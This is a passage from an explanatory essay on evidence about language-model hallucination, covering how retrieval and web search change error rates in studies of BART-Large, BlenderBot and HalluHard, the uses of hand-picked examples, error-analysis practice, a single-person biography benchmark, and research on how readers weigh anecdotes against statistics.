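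The label can also be lost when an example is reprinted. *This Chatbot Does Its Research*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reprints one of the pairs. Its caption, "Example comparing a nonaugmented model (left) to a model with internet-augmentation (right)", is nearly the same as the original but omits the words "cherry picked".

### How much retrieval reduced the error rate

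Shuster and colleagues tested eight retrieval systems built on BART-Large, which had hallucination rates between 7.9% and 21.5%, compared with 68.2% without retrieval. They summarise this as "reducing hallucinated responses by over 60%". That matches the best system's drop of 60.3 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 88%. If "over 60%" is read as a relative reduction, it is true of all eight systems and understates the best result.

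Chance can't explain a gap this large. With 100 responses per system, the 95% interval for the best system's improvement runs from about 50 to 71 points. The 7.9% is probably somewhat too low, since it is the lowest of eight results, and the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below its true value.

Komeili and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Crowdworkers marked 7.1% of BART-Large's 764 responses as factually incorrect, and 5.3% of the search model's 757. For two independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference between rates r₁ and r₂ is:

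r₁ − r₂ ± 1.96 × √(r₁ × (1 − r₁) / n₁ + r₂ × (1 − r₂) / n₂)

This gives 1.8 points, plus or minus 2.4, an interval from −0.6 to 4.2. Search may have prevented a few errors per hundred responses, or none. Because the responses come from fewer than 100 conversations per model, the true interval is probably wider. If this clustering doubled the standard error, the interval would run from −3.0 to 6.6. A study would need around 2,800 independent responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

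The search model's other gains were clearer. Crowdworkers found 81.4% of its responses engaging and 76.1% consistent, compared with 69.9% and 66.5% for BART-Large. The four pairs illustrate an improvement in accuracy, where the evidence for search is weakest.

Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, later used the same procedure on BlenderBot 1 and its successor, BlenderBot 2, which uses search. The error rate was 9.1% for BlenderBot 1 and 4.2% for BlenderBot 2, with roughly 800 responses each. The interval for this difference, 2.5 to 7.4 points, excludes zero. It would still do so if clustering doubled the standard error, but only barely.

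| Comparison | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, human conversations, best retrieval system | 68.2% | 7.9% | 60.3 | 88% |
| BART-Large, human conversations, worst retrieval system | 68.2% | 21.5% | 46.7 | 68% |
| BART-Large, live chats | 7.1% | 5.3% | 1.8 | 25% |
| BlenderBot 1 and 2, live chats | 9.1% | 4.2% | 4.9 | 54% |

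Missed errors alone can't explain the small relative fall in the third row. If crowdworkers noticed the same share of each model's errors, both rates would shrink in proportion and the relative fall would stay the same. Wrongly flagging correct responses, however, would make the relative fall look smaller. For example, if crowdworkers noticed half of all errors and flagged 4% of correct responses, the true rates would be 6.7% and 2.8%, a fall of 58%.

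The human conversations in the 2021 study also favoured retrieval more than the live chats did. One speaker in each had drawn on Wikipedia, which the retrieval systems searched, so a useful passage usually existed. In the live chats, the search model had to find something relevant on the open web.

#### Other differences between the models

If a model with retrieval makes fewer errors, retrieval may not be the only reason. BlenderBot 2 also differs from BlenderBot 1 in its training. In the 2022 study, Shuster and colleagues retrained BlenderBot 1 from a different base model, pretrained on general text as well as Reddit discussions. This version still had no retrieval, but crowdworkers marked it as factually incorrect less often. A change in training might therefore have closed some of the gap between BlenderBot 1 and 2 without retrieval.

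BlenderBot 2 also stated fewer facts. Crowdworkers judged 27.9% of its turns knowledgeable, compared with 36.2% for BlenderBot 1. Per 100 knowledgeable turns, BlenderBot 1 had 25 incorrect and BlenderBot 2 had 15, a relative fall of 40% instead of 54%.

The comparison is closer for BART-Large, since both versions in each study started from the same pretrained weights. But the retrieval versions were also trained to reply with documents in their input, which could change their replies even when the documents are useless. Giving a retrieval model irrelevant pages would test this. If its error rate stayed low, the pages' content couldn't be the reason.

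### Web search in newer models

Fan and colleagues ran two of the models in HalluHard both with and without web search. As before, the rates for programming are per response and the other rates are per claim.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
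| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by 29%. The rate was higher with search in two cases, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but they make it unlikely that search helped much in those cases. A pair of GPT-5.2 answers chosen to show search helping could illustrate a real improvement if the answers are about medicine, but the measurements show no such improvement on legal cases.

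The versions with and without search shared only the opening question. The follow-up questions depended on each conversation, so neither version had the handicap of replaying questions written for the other. But the later questions may not have been equally hard.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing unsupported claims about real ones. On research papers, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a failed citation from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, the two shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they often cited papers whose full text they hadn't read. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains much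 of the difference between them.

Language models answer short questions with a single correct answer far more accurately when they can search. Fan and colleagues cite 90% accuracy on SimpleQA for a version of GPT-4o with search, whereas GPT-4o without search got 38.2% right. GPT-5 with thinking and search reached 95.1%, which is close to the maximum possible because about 3% of the questions are faulty. A paired example from SimpleQA would therefore be fairly typical of that test, but a poor guide to long answers about research papers.

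### Mistakes that remain with retrieval

Komeili and colleagues' lemon-picked conversations show their search model failing in three different ways, and they describe a fourth:

- **The model has the right information but garbles it.** It credited Bruno Mars with work on "Bodak Yellow", a song by Cardi B. He had collaborated with her on other songs, and the model mixed up the evidence.
- **The search query leaves out something essential.** In a conversation that mentioned a venue called Elsewhere, the model omitted the name from its query and then didn't refer to the venue in its reply.
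- **The model selects the wrong information.** Asked about a paper, it named the authors of a related one.
- **The model ignores the right information.** It gives a generic reply instead, as models without retrieval often do.

Only the first and third of these necessarily produce a false statement. A reply that ignores a venue or falls back on generalities may be unhelpful without being a hallucination.

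For retrieval to correct an error, the model has to write a good query, the search has to return a page with the answer, and the model has to select the right passage and reproduce it accurately. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently, all four would work only 66% of the time. In Komeili and colleagues' tests, the model's queries led only about 25% of the time to a page that a human had used for the same reply, though other pages may have contained the same facts.

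Their experiments also suggest that finding pages is only part of the problem. They measured how much the wording of each model's replies overlapped with the sentences a human had drawn on, on a scale from 0 to 100. BART-Large scored 6.8 without search and 7.0 with it. When the researchers supplied the pages the human had used, the score rose to 9.6, and when they supplied the exact sentences, it rose to 23.1. Overlap doesn't measure accuracy, but most of the gain came from supplying the right sentences, which a search engine doesn't pick out.

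Shuster and colleagues tried to address this in 2022 with SeeKeR, a system that writes out the relevant passage as a separate step before composing its reply. Its error rate was about the same as BlenderBot 2's (3.9% compared with 4.2%), but 46.5% of its turns were knowledgeable, compared with 27.9% for BlenderBot 2.

Retrieving more documents can add errors. In the 2021 study by Shuster and colleagues, the best system's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it retrieved 25 documents instead of five. This suggests that a lack of information isn't the only cause of hallucination. The researchers noticed that systems designed to combine information across documents were especially prone to hallucinate.

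A fabrication from a model without retrieval therefore doesn't show that the missing retrieval caused it. The Bruno Mars error came from a model that had searched, but it looks just like the confusions between similar people that BART-Large produces from its weights. To find the cause of a particular error, someone could give the model a passage with the right answer and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, retrieval could have fixed the error, provided the search found such a passage. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is how the model uses information.

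Even a successful repair leaves open why the model invented an answer instead of abstaining.

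## What examples reveal that an average hides, and how to report them

Picked examples are poor evidence of how often a model errs, but they can expose a fault that a measurement has missed. In 2020, human judges compared BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between people and preferred BlenderBot's 49% of the time, nearly a tie. Roller and colleagues wrote that they were nowhere near as close to solving open-ended conversation as this result suggested, and they published examples of failures that had barely affected the result.

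The judges read two complete conversations side by side and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" They didn't have to check facts, and the conversations contained few. Crowdworkers had opened each conversation with "Hi!" and continued for at least 14 turns, mostly getting to know the chatbot. Roller and colleagues believe such chats rarely go deep enough into a topic to expose factual errors. BlenderBot also tended to change the subject, which kept it away from harder questions. The researchers suspect it learned to do this from ConvAI2, a set of training conversations in which strangers get to know each other.

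Suppose a chatbot gets half of all specific factual questions wrong, but only one in 50 of its turns answers such a question. Then 1% of its turns contain a factual error. If each conversation has seven turns, about 93% of conversations contain no errors, and a judge who reads only a few conversations will probably not see any.

Roller and colleagues found another fault that their judges could hardly have noticed. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with six in the same number of human messages. A single "Do you have any pets?" is normal, so the repetition only becomes obvious across many conversations. When the researchers retrained the chatbot to repeat itself less, the count fell to 60, but judges found it no more engaging.

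The researchers' diagnosis has less support where it blames the shortness of the conversations for concealing faults. They collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and compared the second halves with the original short conversations, but found no significant drop in quality. They concluded that the conversations needed to be even longer, or that judges needed to read each one as a whole.

They also suggested giving people a topic to discuss in depth. Later studies at the same lab did something similar, with live chats about a character's interest. Crowdworkers flagged 5.1% and 9.1% of BlenderBot 1's responses in these chats as factually incorrect. Nobody was asked to flag errors in the "Hi!" conversations, so we can't tell how much of these rates came from the topics and how much from asking about errors.

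The 49% also depends on who the humans were. They were Google employees, some of whom may have known each other. When judges compared BlenderBot with pairs of crowdworkers instead, it won 56% of the time, though this lead was not statistically significant.

### What a picked example is good for

An example can show what type of error a model makes. BlenderBot sometimes asked people what pets they had after they had mentioned their dog, and it wrongly credited two survival games to the same makers. Fixing the first error requires better use of the conversation, and fixing the second requires better knowledge, but a low score for engagingness wouldn't distinguish them. A 2021 paper on natural language generation (NLG) by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, makes this point about ratings in general, citing a competition in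 which systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently.

Examples also show how bad a model's outputs can get, which an average doesn't, so it makes sense to search for the worst ones. Someone who reads 3,000 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the worst 0.1%. The worst output found shows only that outputs can be at least that bad, since there may be worse ones that nobody has seen.

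Finally, a lemon-picked example can show whether a test detects a particular kind of error. Roller and colleagues could have shown their judges the conversation with the invented Italian footballer to see whether BlenderBot's score fell. If it didn't, the test would be unable to detect fabricated facts of that kind, however many conversations the judges read. A few examples are enough, however rare the error is, because the conclusion is about the test. Likewise, HalluHard's annotator rejected a real article over one wrong page number, and that single case shows that the test's hallucination rate can include trivial errors.

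A test can miss an error and still be a good test. If people use a chatbot only to talk about pets and hobbies, a test made of such conversations correctly gives little weight to the chatbot's errors about AI researchers. BlenderBot's failures show that its test barely covered factual questions. Whether the test should have covered them depends on what people would use the chatbot for.

### Too few errors in print

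Many papers have the opposite problem and show no errors at all. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tried to catalogue the mistakes that text-generating systems make, using papers from a series of conferences on the subject, but gave up because too few papers described any. They then counted the papers that did. They define an error analysis as one that identifies the errors in a set of outputs, sorts them into categories and reports how common each category is. Among papers whose main contributions included a text-generating system, none of 16 had an error analysis in 2010, one of 20 did in 2015, and four of 35 did in 2020. Of these 71 papers, 42 didn't mention any errors in the output.

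Researchers can choose the outputs for an error analysis in three ways:

- **At random.** This gives the least biased picture of the system, and it is the only one of the three that yields an error rate for the whole set of outputs.
- **By type of input.** The researchers pick a kind of question, such as ones they expect to be hard, and analyse every answer to it.
- **By score.** They take outputs that people or a program rated poorly, to find out what lowered the rating.

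Choosing hard questions differs from lemon-picking because the researchers also count the correct answers. Davis did this with GPT-3 when he listed every question he had tried with his prompt. Choosing by score depends on the outputs themselves, so the share of errors among the chosen outputs will usually be well above the system's error rate. In all three cases, van Miltenburg and colleagues advise against reusing outputs that the developers examined while building the system, because the developers have probably already fixed those errors.

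Sorting errors into categories is hard because the same error can fit more than one. Suppose a match report gives player A two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. The report may have the wrong number or the wrong player, and annotators can't tell which from the text alone. One solution is to rank the categories in advance, so that annotators always mark such a case as a wrong name, for example. Without a rule like this, two teams could find the same errors but report different counts for each category.

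*Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, a 2023 follow-up by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, contrasts error analysis with the more common practice of printing hand-picked "cherries" and "lemons". They asked researchers what kept them from doing error analyses and received 72 responses, though fewer people answered each question. Of 32 people, 26 agreed that they would be more likely to do an error analysis if they had more time. The figure was 24 of 32 each for money and for more attention from reviewers, but only 16 of 31 for longer page limits. Respondents also wanted annotation tools, available annotators, more collaborators, a ready-made list of error types and a template for crowdsourcing.

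People who answer a survey about error analysis probably like it more than most. Of the 37 who said whether they had ever done an error analysis, 25 said yes. Even so, 17 of 30 called the work boring or tedious, though some of them also found it enjoyable. In another survey the paper cites, about 23% of papers from three conferences in 2021 included error analyses. Automated annotators like HalluHard's have since made the work faster, but someone still has to check a sample of their output.

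### One man's biography as a test

Kyunghyun Cho could tell which parts of GPT-3's biography of him were false because he knew his own career. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) uses the same approach to measure hallucination. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, sent many models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply. He says he tested 29 models, but his results table lists 33. He set the randomness of the outputs to zero where a model allowed it.

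Thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and a small open model from OpenAI made at least ten. Some models gave the wrong year for Monperrus's doctorate or invented a research group for him to lead. Grok 4 said he was interested in photography, which few annotators could have ruled out, but Monperrus knew it was false.

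This is much better evidence than a screenshot of the worst reply. All the models got the same prompt, Monperrus also published the error counts for the ones that did well, and nobody had to guess whether an obscure claim was true. Readers can see that Grok 4's nine errors were unusual, which that biography alone could not have shown.

The counts are harder to use as a ranking. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, and Monperrus didn't adjust for length. The shortest came from GPT-5-nano, which made no errors, and the longest from the model that made at least ten. GPT-5-nano did very badly on HalluHard. The two results aren't directly comparable, but its biography may have been free of errors largely because it was short. Dividing the errors by the number of claims would have helped. Even then, if a reply makes 20 independent claims and none is false, the error rate per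 claim could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

A single biography shows even less about how a model would describe other people. One clean result rules out only failure rates above 95%. Training text also probably contains far more about Monperrus than about most people, because he is an academic with publications, a web page and colleagues who cite him. He argues that he is a fair stand-in for an average person because he isn't widely known. When one of the models he queried answered that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, he agreed, but counted the missing biography as a different kind of failure.

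If 100 people each checked a model's biography of them, the share containing a mistake would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Monperrus proposes adding more researchers. The organisers would have to choose people at random, because someone who has already seen a chatbot make mistakes about them is more likely to volunteer. They would also have to keep the correct answers private. Monperrus's paper prints the correct facts about him next to the false ones, so later models may do well simply because they trained on it.

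He also tested whether language models could do the checking. Given a list of the false statements he had already found, Gemini 3 Pro identified 87.5% of their occurrences in the biographies, and almost everything it flagged was on his list. This would save time when testing more models, but it can't catch false statements that aren't on the list.

### How readers weigh an example against a rate

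Whether stories persuade people more than statistics depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. It found that anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the issue concerned their health or a severe threat, and that statistics had more influence otherwise.

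Whether stories or statistics persuade more also depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health campaigns, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger effect on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) also found that stories increased people's intention to act, and their perception of risk. If people respond to stories about hallucinations in the same way, the story of *Mata v. Avianca* might discourage a lawyer from using a chatbot without much changing the lawyer's estimate of how often chatbots invent cases.

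People also remember stories longer than statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%. A reader who at first gives an average and an example their proper weight may therefore remember mainly the example a day later.

Corrections may not fully remove the effect of a story. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false stories had a substantial lasting effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had little or none. Someone who learns that a screenshot was fake might still think a little worse of the chatbot.

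The closest parallel to printing a lemon beside an error rate is a study of medical decisions. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 headache patients. Some participants also read about one patient from the trial. When the injections had worked for that patient, participants' opinions were about the same as with the statistic alone. Participants who read about a patient the injections hadn't helped rated the treatment as less effective and were less willing to try it, even though the 87.3% already included that patient's result.

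Adding a success story didn't reliably offset the effect of the failure story. A picture of 100 small figures, coloured to show how many patients benefited, raised people's opinion of the treatment, but the failure story still lowered it by about as much as it did without the picture. Papers that print cherry-picked and lemon-picked conversations side by side may therefore leave readers more pessimistic than the error rate warrants. This extra pessimism can be justified, because a hallucination can reveal a kind of error that readers hadn't considered, whereas the patient's story contained nothing new.

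How strange an error looks also affects whether people choose to use a chatbot. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a mostly accurate chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were about equally useless, but half the participants saw ones that were further from what the person had asked. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Of the participants who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

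Strange errors are also the most likely to spread, but plausible ones could do more harm because people are more likely to believe them. A fan will laugh at the claim that Thierry Henry was born in 1931 but might not notice if a chatbot said 1976, which is also wrong.

An example of one model hallucinating may also lead readers to distrust other models unfairly. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as calculating benefits. People generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised from one person's failure to other people. They did so because they regard AI systems as much alike, but models' hallucination rates differ greatly.

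### What to publish with an example

Readers could avoid many of these mistakes if people who publish examples included nine pieces of information with them. For each piece, the table lists the mistake it would prevent and whether Roller and colleagues supplied it for BlenderBot's reply about Wojciech Zaremba.

| Information | Mistake it prevents | BlenderBot on Zaremba |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Taking the worst output for a typical one | Yes: they present it as a failure that they created |
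| Search effort | Treating an error found on the 300th try like one found on the first | No |
| Full prompt | Blaming the model for an answer that the prompt encouraged | Partly: the exchange, but no mention of whether the model had also received a persona |
| Sampling settings | Taking one of many possible answers for the only one | Yes, for the standard version of the model |
| Model version and date | Retrying the example on a changed model and concluding that it was fake | Version yes, date no |
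| Whether search was off | Blaming the model's weights for an error on a web page | Yes: no retrieval |
| Who checked the facts, and how | Trusting an annotator who guessed | Partly: the correct facts, but not who checked them |
| Error rate on a random sample | Using the example as if it were a rate | No: only that errors were relatively rare in ordinary chats |
| Complete logs | Overlooking correct answers or earlier messages that someone cut | Partly: the crowdworkers' conversations, with no mention of the researchers' own |

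Roller and colleagues make up for some of the gaps by publishing the model. BlenderBot's standard settings use beam search, which involves no randomness, so the same conversation should produce the same reply. Anyone can download the weights, rerun the example and try other names, so the missing date matters little. Readers often can't do this with a chatbot that runs only on a company's servers, so the date and settings matter much more there.

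The paper shows two fabricated biographies, Zaremba's and Amon Tobin's, but doesn't report how many names the researchers tried, which makes a big difference to what we can infer. If they tried only those two, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of that kind is above 22%. If they tried 50 names and the model fabricated nothing for the other 48, we can only be 95% confident that the rate is above about 0.7%.

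A reader could still estimate the missing error rate for ordinary chats by checking a random sample of BlenderBot's messages for factual errors. The released logs should contain at least 700 of its messages. The estimate would replace "relatively rarely" with a number, though only for conversations that open with "Hi!".

Someone who posts a screenshot can't be expected to label a random sample, but they can state the prompt, the model, the date, whether search was off and the number of tries in a short caption. The number of tries is hard to reconstruct afterwards, so anyone who might publish an example should count from the first try.
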